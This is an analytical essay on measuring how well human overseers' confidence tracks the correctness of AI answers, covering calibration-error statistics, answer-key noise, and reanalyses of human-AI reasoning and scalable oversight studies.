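The overseer's confidence averaged 75% across all answers, and 75% of the answers were correct, so the overseer was not overconfident overall. On the 50 wrong answers, confidence averaged 66%. Reporting that figure alone would be accurate but would suggest gross overconfidence, because the researcher selected those answers for being wrong, which the overseer couldn't know.

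For any calibrated overseer whose stated probabilities have mean m and variance V,

mean confidence on wrong answers = m − V/(1 − m)

mean confidence on correct answers = m + V/m

Here m is 0.75 and V is 0.0225, which gives average confidence of 66% on wrong answers and 78% on right ones. A calibrated overseer's confidence on wrong answers can fall far below their overall average only if V is large, which requires them to discriminate well between right and wrong answers. Confidence on wrong answers also rises as the AI gets more accurate. If an AI is right 98% of the time and an overseer sensibly writes 98% beside every answer, their confidence on its errors is also 98%.

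Forecasters have the same problem. In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) describes a supermarket that predicts how many of each item it will sell. Sales can't be negative, so every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, however good the forecasts were. Likewise, any confidence above zero in a wrong answer was too high.

Judging people only on cases that turned out badly also rewards them for exaggerating risk. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated one forecaster who made the best possible predictions and another who added 2.5 to each of those predictions. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the first and 2.51 for the second. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the average errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the second forecaster looked better. An overseer judged only on cases where the AI was wrong would do best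 by doubting every output.

To measure overconfidence, researchers must compare each stated probability with the share of correct answers among all the answers given that probability, right or wrong. To find out whether overseers sense errors, they can compare confidence on wrong answers with confidence on correct ones. For a calibrated overseer, the formulas give an expected gap of V/(m(1 − m)). Ada and Ben, the reviewers from the first section, both used 90% and 50% equally often and were right 70% of the time, so each should show a gap of 19 points. Ada averages 76% on her right verdicts and 57% on her wrong ones, which matches the expected gap, while Ben averages 70% on both and so shows no gap.

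*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants' confidence in their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged about 5.8 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was incorrect. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny, so confidence was of little use for detecting bad advice. The average for incorrect advice also combines participants who followed it with those who recognized it as bad and overruled it. These groups need to be separated, because the participants who overruled bad advice should be confident.

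Another sound approach is to change the AI's accuracy and see whether confidence follows. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), a deceptive assistant silently replaced a helpful one in the last round for some participants. When these participants hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to around 20%, but their confidence stayed almost the same as with the helpful assistant. They were badly overconfident in that round, though their confidence may have been reasonable given what they had seen, since the assistant had been reliable until then.

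### Mistakes in the answer key

The calculations so far assume that researchers know which answers are correct. If a share ε of the labels in the answer key are wrong at random, a true hit rate of h appears as

h′ = (1 − ε)h + ε(1 − h)

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 99% appears as about 94%, 90% as 86%, and 60% as 59%. Label errors therefore flatten the curve, as noisy reports do, and they distort it most at the top of the scale. No overseer can appear to be right more than 95% of the time, so one who is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence will look 5 points overconfident. This matters more as AI outputs improve, because overseers will have good reason to give very high probabilities more often.

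If researchers know ε, they can recover the true rate as (h′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). They can estimate ε by having two experts label the same sample independently. Experts who each make random errors 5% of the time will disagree on 9.5% of the items. But experts also share misconceptions, which their disagreements won't reveal. If the overseer shares them too, the bias reverses. An overseer who is right 90% of the time will seem to be right 95% of the time if half of their errors match errors in the key and the rest of the key is correct.

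Rechecking only the items where a confident overseer disagreed with the answer key also biases the result. Every correction raises the overseer's hit rate, while wrong labels that match a wrong verdict are never corrected. Rechecking a random sample of all the items avoids this.

The blood-cell experiment used images that three specialists had classified unanimously. Requiring agreement makes errors in the answer key rarer, but it probably also excludes the most ambiguous cells, where overseers would most need to express doubt.

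### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Even with a perfect answer key, ECE tends to come out too high. It adds up the absolute gaps between stated probabilities and hit rates, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel across groups of verdicts. If an overseer gives 70% to ten verdicts, the hit rate will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, even if each verdict has a 70% chance of being right.

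The table gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated overseer whose stated probabilities are spread evenly from 50% to 100% and sorted into groups of equal width.

| Verdicts | Groups | Average ECE of a perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.02 |

This bias can also make weaker overseers look worse calibrated than stronger ones, because the share of correct verdicts varies more by chance when the probability of being right is near 50%. With 20 verdicts in a group, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy is 9 points for a calibrated overseer who states 55% and less than 4 for one who states 95%. A study that computes ECE for each person could find that the least accurate overseers have the worst scores even if everyone is perfectly calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns of the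 same problem in machine learning, where the size of the overestimate may differ between models.

The bias is smaller when real miscalibration is large, because chance then seldom changes which side of the diagonal a group falls on. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 test items for language models. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation across subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The drop in standard deviation is somewhat exaggerated because any two subsets of 500 share many items.

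Sorting verdicts into fewer, wider confidence groups reduces the effect of chance but can hide real errors. Suppose an overseer is 82% confident in each of 50 verdicts and 98% confident in each of another 50, but is right on 92% of the first set and 88% of the second. In a single group from 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the two 10-point errors cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) divides the total bias into a part due to grouping and a part due to limited data. One part can be positive while the other is negative, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the usual estimate of calibration error can be too high or too low in finite samples.

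People tend to use round numbers, so researchers can often group verdicts by the exact percentage and avoid the first problem. If they use wider groups, they need to decide where to put round numbers that fall on a boundary. In the blood-cell experiment, the researchers used five groups and calculated everything twice, once with boundary values in the lower group and once in the upper, then averaged the results. With 100 judgments per person before the AI and 120 after, chance could have added at most about 0.013 to the squared calibration errors. The extra 20 judgments could explain only about 0.002 of the 0.020 improvement.

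### Corrected estimates

For squared calibration error, the correction is simple. If a group has nₖ verdicts, a hit rate of hₖ and a stated probability of fₖ, its corrected contribution is

(fₖ − hₖ)² − hₖ(1 − hₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

The second term estimates how much luck adds to the first. If an overseer assigns 75% confidence to 20 verdicts and gets 16 right, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0084, which leaves −0.0059. Negative values allow the corrected figure to average zero for a calibrated overseer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends corrected estimates for testing calibration, because tests using uncorrected estimates reject well-calibrated models too often. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a range for the squared error, which is more informative than a single figure from a small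 study.

Correcting the ordinary ECE is harder. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes a heuristic, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains step by step. The heuristic treats each group's observed hit rate as the true one, simulates new hit rates around it, and subtracts the amount by which the simulated gaps exceed the observed ones. For well-calibrated overseers, this removes only part of the bias, because the observed hit rates already contain random error. If that error is normally distributed, the method removes about two-fifths of a perfect overseer's bias, so the 0.07 in the table would fall to about 0.04.

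Other methods don't fix the number of groups in advance. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding groups as long as the hit rate rises from each group to the next. That makes sense for overseers whose confidence is broadly informative, but not for a set of misleading answers on which the most confident verdicts may be the least accurate.

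*V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction curve on one set of data and uses it to estimate calibration error on another. For absolute error, the curve only has to show correctly whether each stated probability is too high or too low. Where the curve is wrong about this, the estimate is too low, so noise doesn't inflate the measured miscalibration.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort all n judgments by stated probability and multiply each error by the next one:

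rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − fᵢ)(cᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁)

As before, cᵢ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the overseer is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average zero. Overconfidence at some level tends to make neighbouring errors there negative together, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it can underestimate it if miscalibration changes sharply between nearby probabilities. Chatterjee and Barber explain that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without some assumption about how sharply miscalibration changes.

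A corrected estimate is still imprecise. For the overseer in the table with 100 verdicts, chance alone gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.02. Ben's squared calibration error is 0.04, only twice that, so even the miscalibration of an overseer who is right 70% of the time when 90% confident would barely be detectable.

Budescu and Johnson deal with small groups by fitting a statistical model to all the judgments at once, with a separate adjustment for each person. They reanalysed an experiment in which people stated their confidence before basketball shots from seven distances. The model showed that participants who had been told to avoid overconfidence were better calibrated (p = 0.003), while an analysis of raw hit rates did not detect the difference (p = 0.12).

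In the model, the calibration curve was also much steeper with all distances pooled than at any single distance. People knew that long shots were harder, but at a given distance their confidence did not reliably predict whether they would score. Similarly, an overseer who knows that an AI is worse at tax law than at arithmetic could have a reasonably good calibration curve across both subjects without being able to tell which of its tax answers are wrong.

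## Do people who work with AI misjudge how often they are right?

People who answered 20 law-school admission questions with ChatGPT got about 13 right but thought they had got about 17 right (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*). The paper also reports that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. The evidence for the average overestimation is solid, but the evidence for the second claim is much weaker because it depends on scores that are affected a lot by luck and on a model that can't detect a metacognitive deficit.

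### Thirteen right, seventeen estimated

In the first study, 246 people in the US answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT-4o open beside each question, and had to send it at least one message per question. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with the 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in a study by Jansen and colleagues. The second study had its own group without AI, and the researchers promised both groups extra pay for accurate estimates.

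| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.88 | 2.44 | 3.59 |
| Average estimated score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Average overestimation | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

These figures come from the preprint. The article appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* on 27 October, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Koch (2026) reviews the journal version in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and reports the same sample sizes and similar performance gains and overestimation.

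Regression to the mean can't explain the average overestimation, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out across a whole group. The upper limit of 20 can't explain it either, since a limit like that can only lower estimates. Promising extra pay didn't eliminate the overestimation.

But the second study found no sign that AI made the overestimation worse. People without AI overestimated by 3.9 questions, and people with AI by 3.8. In the first study, AI appeared to roughly double the bias, but only by comparison with people whom other researchers had recruited. The second study's comparison is imperfect too, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

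Participants' estimates of their own scores were close to their estimates of what ChatGPT would score alone. Those who scored 14 thought on average that they had got 17.4 right and that ChatGPT would have got 17.7. Those who scored 16 estimated 17.7 for themselves and 18.0 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT actually averaged 13.65 over 100 runs on its own. Many participants did little more than pass on its answers. About three-quarters of participants' messages largely repeated the question, and the researchers classed 59% of participants as relying heavily on the AI without examining its answers.

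Someone who copies an AI's answers will score about the same as the AI, so they can estimate their own score well only if they know how accurate the AI is. These participants seem mainly to have misjudged ChatGPT's accuracy. If it had got 17 questions right, the same estimates would have been nearly perfect. The overestimation of 3.5 questions therefore describes how people judged one AI on one set of questions, and may be quite different for another AI or set.

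Fernandes and colleagues also report that 55% of participants did better than ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT averaged 13.65, so the 55% includes everyone who scored 14 or more. Many people who just copied its answers would have reached 14 by chance.

### How much of a score was luck?

Fernandes and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by score to look for the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The table shows the groups from the first study.

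| Score | People | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The researchers call these groups quartiles, but so many people had the same score that the groups are very unequal in size, and in three of them everyone had the same score. The estimates of those three groups differ by only 0.3 questions, while their scores rise by two, so overestimation falls by 1.7 questions from the lowest-scoring of the three to the highest. By this measure, the Dunning–Kruger pattern is still present with AI, because the lowest group overestimated itself significantly more than the highest in both studies.

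Whether this means anything depends on how reliable the scores are. The Kuder–Richardson formula 21, or KR-21, estimates the reliability of a test from the number of questions k, the average score M and the standard deviation s:

λ = k/(k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M)/(k s²)]

The term M(k − M)/k is the variance that luck alone would produce if everyone had the same chance on every question. In the first study it is 4.6, while the actual variance was 8.3, so more than half of the variance could be luck. The formula gives a reliability of 0.47 for the first study. For the second, it gives 0.27 with AI and 0.64 without. The scores are less reliable with AI because people who rely on the same program differ less in how well they do, while luck affects their scores about as much as it does without AI.

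With reliabilities this low, luck could produce most of the pattern. The correlations and standard deviations in the first study imply that estimates rose by 0.41 for each extra question right, so overestimation fell by 0.59. If everyone's estimate had instead risen point for point with their true skill, and nobody could sense their own luck, overestimation would still have fallen by 0.53 per question (1 minus the reliability of 0.47). In the second study, overestimation fell by 0.56 per question with AI, and it would have fallen by 0.73 from luck alone.

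However, KR-21 assumes that all questions are equally hard, and it underestimates reliability when they aren't. In the first study, nobody scored above 16, but about 11 of the 246 people would have if everyone had had a 65% chance of getting each question right. This is probably because ChatGPT gave wrong answers to a few questions nearly every time and most people followed it. If nobody could get four of the questions right and the other 16 were equally hard, the reliability would be 0.75, and luck would account for only 0.25 of the 0.59.

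Luck could therefore explain between about two-fifths and nine-tenths of the slope in the first study. The researchers published their data, so someone could narrow this range by calculating reliability from the answers to each question.

Comparing the quartile plots with and without AI also can't show whether AI changed people's self-knowledge, because the plots mix any real change with two other effects. In the second study, the difference in overestimation between the lowest and highest groups was 0.73 standard deviations with AI and 1.42 without. But scores were closer together with AI, so subtracting them from the estimates produces a smaller difference between the groups. Lower reliability has the opposite effect and makes the slope steeper.

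### What the noise parameter measures

Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that quartile plots can mislead, so they base their claim on a statistical model. It gives each person a skill θ and describes their score and their estimate as

score ~ Binomial(20, Φ(θ))

estimate ~ Binomial(20, Φ((θ + b)/σ))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In this model, b is a bias that everyone in a group shares, not the slope that had this letter in earlier sections. The researchers call σ "metacognitive noise". On their account, a Dunning–Kruger effect requires b to be above 0 and σ to be above 1.

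| Group | b | σ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen's participants, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 (1.69 to 1.88) |
| Study 1, with AI | 0.45 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 (1.18 to 1.96) |
| Study 2, with AI | 0.63 | 1.13 (0.93 to 1.36) |

The bias is above 0 in every group, but with AI σ is close to 1. The researchers conclude that AI removes the effect.

In the model, σ divides people's skill, so it sets how steeply their estimates rise as skill rises. Despite its name, it doesn't add randomness to the estimates. When σ is 1.78, estimates rise a little over half as fast as skill on the model's scale. Earlier sections described similarly shallow slopes, which can occur when everyone has an equally vague idea of how good they are. Since the model has only one σ for each group, it can't show whether weak performers know less about their own skill than strong ones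 do. A fall in σ therefore isn't evidence that a metacognitive deficit has disappeared.

People can also overestimate themselves by different amounts when σ is 1. The table shows what two people would estimate, based on the values from the first study.

| True hit rate | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 72% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

With AI, the weaker person overestimates their hit rate by 17 points and the stronger one by 10. The model therefore still predicts that weaker performers overestimate themselves more, even though this effect is supposed to be absent among people using AI. This happens because the same shift in θ changes the hit rate less as the hit rate approaches 100%.

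The model's σ may also be too low for people using AI, for two reasons. First, the model assumes, as KR-21 does, that a person has the same chance of being right on every question. If this assumption overstates the luck in the scores, the model corrects for too much luck and makes the link between skill and estimates look too steep.

The second is that the model does not allow for some people being more optimistic than others. The 59 people who scored exactly 14 gave estimates with a standard deviation of 2.9 questions, but the binomial formula gives only about 1.5 for people of equal skill. The model can account for the extra variation only by assigning these people different skill levels, so it treats somebody who scored 14 and estimated 20 as more skilled than somebody who scored 14 and estimated 12. Estimates then appear to follow skill more closely than they do, which again lowers σ.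 This is probably a bigger problem with AI, because in the first study estimates varied more than scores, with a standard deviation of 3.7 for estimates and 2.9 for scores. In the second study, without AI, the two were closer, at 4.1 and 3.6.

In their discussion, Fernandes and colleagues suggest more cautiously that AI may have made people equally skilled yet unaware of their performance. Koch treats the flattened pattern as the most important theoretical result and uses it to build a model in which AI separates people's output from their understanding and self-assessment. These two studies don't show that AI changes how self-knowledge differs between weak and strong performers, though people may well mistake an AI's ability for their own.

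### Confidence in single answers

People could tell their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well with AI (AUC 0.62) and without it (0.61). In the first study, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. An overseer who rechecked the lowest-confidence answers first would find errors only slightly faster than one who picked answers at random.

People rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain" instead of giving a probability, but this has little effect on the finding that they were overconfident. Their average confidence was about 81, while they were right 65% of the time. If "unsure" meant a one-in-five chance of being right instead of no chance, 81 would mean about 84%, and the overconfidence would be greater.

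For 36 of the 246 people, the AUC was no better than chance, which Fernandes and colleagues interpret as a sign of miscalibration. But each person's AUC was calculated from about 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so it is very imprecise. If everyone's true AUC were 0.62, sampling error alone would put roughly 44 people at or below 0.5. For the same reason, the near-zero correlation between AUC and test score in the first study doesn't show that strong and weak performers were equally good at noticing their errors.

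Participants using AI also filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Technical understanding was related to the estimates themselves and hardly at all to the scores, so the correlation doesn't arise just because overestimation is calculated from the scores. But technical understanding explains only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Since the questionnaire relies on self-ratings, the link could also arise because some people rate themselves highly on everything. The other two parts, on critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker correlations with overestimation, between 0.05 and 0.14.

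### When the AI is no longer there

If people overestimate their scores because they trust the AI too much, they may not overestimate what they can do alone. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested 704 people in the UK, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. Before the test, they predicted how many questions they would get right. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise without AI or in one of four conditions with an AI assistant. Some of those with AI also received feedback on how they had used it, earned more points for asking for less help, or both.

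On average, people in every condition did better on the test than they had predicted. Those who practised without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions out of six, and the groups who practised with AI by 0.53 to 0.68. People who had the assistant but no feedback or special points got 77% of the practice problems right. They predicted an average of about 53% for the test and scored 62%. They evidently didn't expect to do as well alone as they had with help.

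Regression to the mean can't explain the underestimation, because Maier and colleagues averaged over whole groups and didn't sort people by score. The limits of the scale are unlikely to explain it either, because the average prediction was near the middle. The result doesn't contradict the overestimation on the LSAT questions, since the tasks were different and people made their predictions before the test. But it shows that people who have worked with AI don't always overestimate their own performance.

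AI may still have raised people's estimates of their scores relative to their actual scores. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between the five conditions (p = 0.22), but an overall test can miss a difference between one group and the other four. Across the groups with AI combined, people underestimated their scores by an average of 0.59 questions, compared with 0.93 without AI. The difference is 0.34 (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.64). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so another study would have to confirm it.

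They also report AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76 for confidence in single test answers. These figures leave out 303 of the 704 people, who got everything right or everything wrong and so have no AUC. Each person gave at most six answers, so the figures are weak evidence about individuals. Comparing them with the 0.62 on the LSAT questions would mix differences between the tasks with differences between the people included.

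### How an AI's presentation changes confidence

The way an AI presents its answers can change people's confidence in them even if the answers are no more accurate. Koch describes experiments with 301 people that Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

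The Dunning–Kruger artefacts can't produce this result, because it comes from comparing average confidence between kinds of explanation, not from sorting people by their scores. Higher confidence would improve calibration among people who trust an AI too little, but on multiple-choice questions, people in this research already thought the models were more accurate than they were.

For example, suppose a firm rechecks every answer that an overseer rates as less than 80% likely to be correct. The AI then starts writing longer explanations, and the overseer's confidence in every answer rises by 5 points. The AUC stays the same, but the firm no longer rechecks answers that the overseer used to rate at 75% to 79%, so it misses the errors among them.

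The blood-cell experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, shows that the way an AI's output is presented can also make people's confidence more accurate. The AI classified 94% of the images correctly, so a well-calibrated version of it had to give extreme probabilities, and for over 80% of the images it gave at most 10% or at least 90%. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their own answers were already that extreme. A novice who is right 73% of the time and copies an AI's 95% confidence will be overconfident by 22 points.

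Only the cautious probabilities helped the novices, although these were badly calibrated for the AI's own accuracy. Squared calibration error improved in the group that saw them, and the change was 0.021 better than in the group that saw only classifications (95% interval 0.008 to 0.034) and 0.026 better than in the group that saw the more certain probabilities (0.013 to 0.039). Practice, regression to the mean and small-sample bias should have affected all three groups about equally.

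The researchers also checked whether the novices had learned which cells were hard to classify. They first corrected the novices' probabilities for any general tendency to be too extreme or too cautious, so that becoming more cautious about everything would not count as learning. If the novices had learned to be surer about easy cells and less sure about hard ones, their corrected probabilities would be more spread out than before. The spread barely increased, and it increased no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only classifications.

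This supports the earlier interpretation that the novices only became more cautious in general. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which working with an AI also moved people's confidence towards the AI's average, which made calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident. The blood-cell experiment tested people in the same session, so it can't show how long the improvement lasts.

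### Do people who overestimate themselves ignore good advice?

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which predates the wide use of chatbots in this research, linked overestimation to relying too little on AI. Its 249 participants answered two batches of six logical reasoning questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

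The researchers divided people by whether they had underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first batch. Those who overestimated themselves agreed with the AI less often, and the researchers concluded that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on AI. Koch repeats this conclusion.

However, the study used the same six questions to measure both whether people overestimated themselves and how much they relied on the AI. Since the advice was usually right, people who rejected more of it tended to score lower, which made their estimates of their own scores more likely to be too high.

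This can produce the result even if everyone is identical. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of accepting each piece of advice, finds the right answer half the time when they reject wrong advice, and estimates that they got four questions right. The last row of the table shows the results the researchers would see.

| | Underestimated | Correct | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
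| Agreed with the AI | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Agreement if everyone were identical | 76% | 82% | 64% |

Among the identical people, those who happened to overestimate themselves agree with the AI 12 to 18 points less often than the others. The difference in the real data is smaller, at 10 to 11 points, so this comparison can't show that people who overestimate themselves ignore good advice, though they may.

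He and colleagues also gave about half of the participants a tutorial between the two batches, which showed the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated themselves on the first batch, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Among those who had overestimated themselves, it rose from 46% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the first group too sure of themselves or less willing to trust the AI. But people who underestimate their score on six questions have often been lucky, so they would tend to do worse on the next six even without a tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy on the second batch (p = 0.12).

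The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial improved people's self-assessment. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the researchers had excluded everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so regression to the mean would have reduced the error even without the tutorial.

The participants who had no tutorial could provide a better test of both findings. Their self-assessments on the second batch would show how much improvement to expect without a tutorial. If those who overestimated themselves on the first batch also rejected more advice on the second, the link between overestimation and reliance couldn't come from measuring both on the same six questions. It might still reflect differences in skill, so researchers would need to compare people who did equally well before they saw the AI's advice.

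## Do scalable oversight experiments show miscalibrated judges?

Most scalable oversight experiments were designed to measure accuracy, but in several, judges also reported their confidence more than once, such as before and after a debate. These repeated reports show whether confidence moves in the right direction when judges receive more evidence. In the clearest sign of miscalibration so far, people who spent 20 minutes checking an AI's wrong answers became more confident that those answers were right.

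### Deferring to the AI without checking it

Bowman and colleagues reported an early success in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either they or the model did alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a different pattern on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On a reading test whose stories were too long to finish in the time allowed, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

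Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the others, for a score of 47.5%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, the pair scores 72%, even though the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone. This strategy requires people to recognize which answers they know, but not to recognize when the AI is wrong. The pair's advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

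The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants first set a slider to show how likely each answer to a question was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and set the slider again. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, without using AI, they set it a third time. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

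A random half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others. In both groups, confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same rise in a second wave of 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

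One possible reason, based on participants' notes, is that many became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. The researchers also suspect that people became more confident when they confirmed any claim in the AI's answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming a few of them is only weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

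Even a calibrated overseer may be confident in wrong answers, so high confidence in them is weak evidence of miscalibration. The change in confidence is better evidence.

### Why confidence in wrong answers should fall

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.10 and 90% becomes 2.20. On this scale, someone who weighs evidence correctly adds the strength of the new evidence to their earlier belief. If E is what an overseer finds in their research,

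log-odds after = log-odds before + ln[P(E | right) / P(E | wrong)]

Here P(E | right) is the chance of finding E if the AI's answer is right, and P(E | wrong) is the chance of finding it if the answer is wrong. Across many wrong answers, the average change is

Σ P(E | wrong) ln[P(E | right) / P(E | wrong)]

This average can't be positive. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, the sum is at most Σ P(E | right) − Σ P(E | wrong), which is 1 − 1 = 0. The average is negative whenever the research helps at all to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The overseer's starting belief doesn't appear in the formula, so even people who trust the AI far too much should, on average, become less confident in its wrong answers.

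Suppose an overseer is 75% sure of an answer and looks for anything that contradicts it. Contradictions are hard to find, so most searches turn up nothing even when the answer is wrong.

| Result of the search | Chance if the answer is right | Chance if it is wrong | Confidence afterwards | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 95% | 80% | 78% | +0.17 |
| A contradiction | 5% | 20% | 43% | −1.39 |

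For wrong answers, the average change in confidence should be 0.8 × 0.17 − 0.2 × 1.39, or −0.14. Most overseers who check a wrong answer will find nothing and should become slightly more confident, but the few who find a contradiction should lose enough confidence to lower the average. The participant who found nothing to dispute the AI may therefore have been right to feel a little surer, but average confidence across all participants should not have risen.

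Regression to the mean can't explain the rise, because Recchia and colleagues grouped the answers by whether the AI was wrong, not by how confident participants had been. Random errors in setting the slider should also cancel out in the average.

The argument applies only to evidence that people gather after reading the AI's answer. In the researchers' earlier study of 192 people, participants reported their confidence before and after a conversation with the AI, and the log-odds they gave to its wrong answers rose by 0.80. This rise isn't a sign of bias, because someone who starts at 50% and learns the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time should move to 75%, a log-odds rise of 1.10, whether or not that particular answer is right. Looking only at the AI's wrong answers picks out the cases where this sensible update misled people. The main experiment avoids the problem because participants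 also reported their confidence after reading the answer and before researching it.

### How much could chance or the AI's track record explain?

Recchia and colleagues show the rise in a graph, and their regression results allow a rough estimate of its size. Among participants without research lists, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17 between the first report and the last. Participants moved 0.72 further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. If w is their movement towards a wrong answer,

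0.75(w + 0.72) − 0.25w = 1.17

so w is about 1.26. Research alone raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.77, which leaves 0.40 for reading the AI's answer. If reading moved people equally far towards right and wrong answers, it moved them by 0.8, because 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 is 0.40. Research then added the remaining 0.46. For somebody who began at 50%, confidence in a wrong answer would have reached 69% after reading it and 78% after the research. The same calculation for the group with research lists gives a rise of about 0.4 from research. If participants were already more suspicious of the wrong answers when they first read them, research must have added more.

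The result depends on only twelve wrong answers, which every participant researched. In the example above, suppose that all participants found the same thing on each question. There would be about a 27% chance that they found at most one contradiction across the twelve questions. In that case, even perfect reasoners would become more confident on average, but their log-odds could rise by at most 0.17.

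If people weigh evidence correctly and the evidence on different questions is independent, the chance that their log-odds on n wrong answers rise by an average of r or more is at most e^(−nr). For twelve answers, this limit is 30% for a rise of 0.1 and 0.8% for a rise of 0.4. So if the estimate of 0.4 is roughly right, an unlucky set of questions probably doesn't explain the rise.

Weighing evidence correctly also requires knowing how often a search would expose a wrong answer. The researchers had reworded many of the questions so that participants couldn't find the answers by searching directly. Participants used to ordinary searches might have expected errors to show up more easily than they did, and their usual way of judging evidence might work better on other questions. The finding was also exploratory, since the researchers' preregistered hypotheses were about whether the research lists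 helped.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that some participants took the AI's track record into account late. One participant, who couldn't resolve a legal question, wrote that they had leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". They could have considered this as soon as they read the answer. If they did so only after their research failed, their confidence would rise even if they hadn't misread anything they found.

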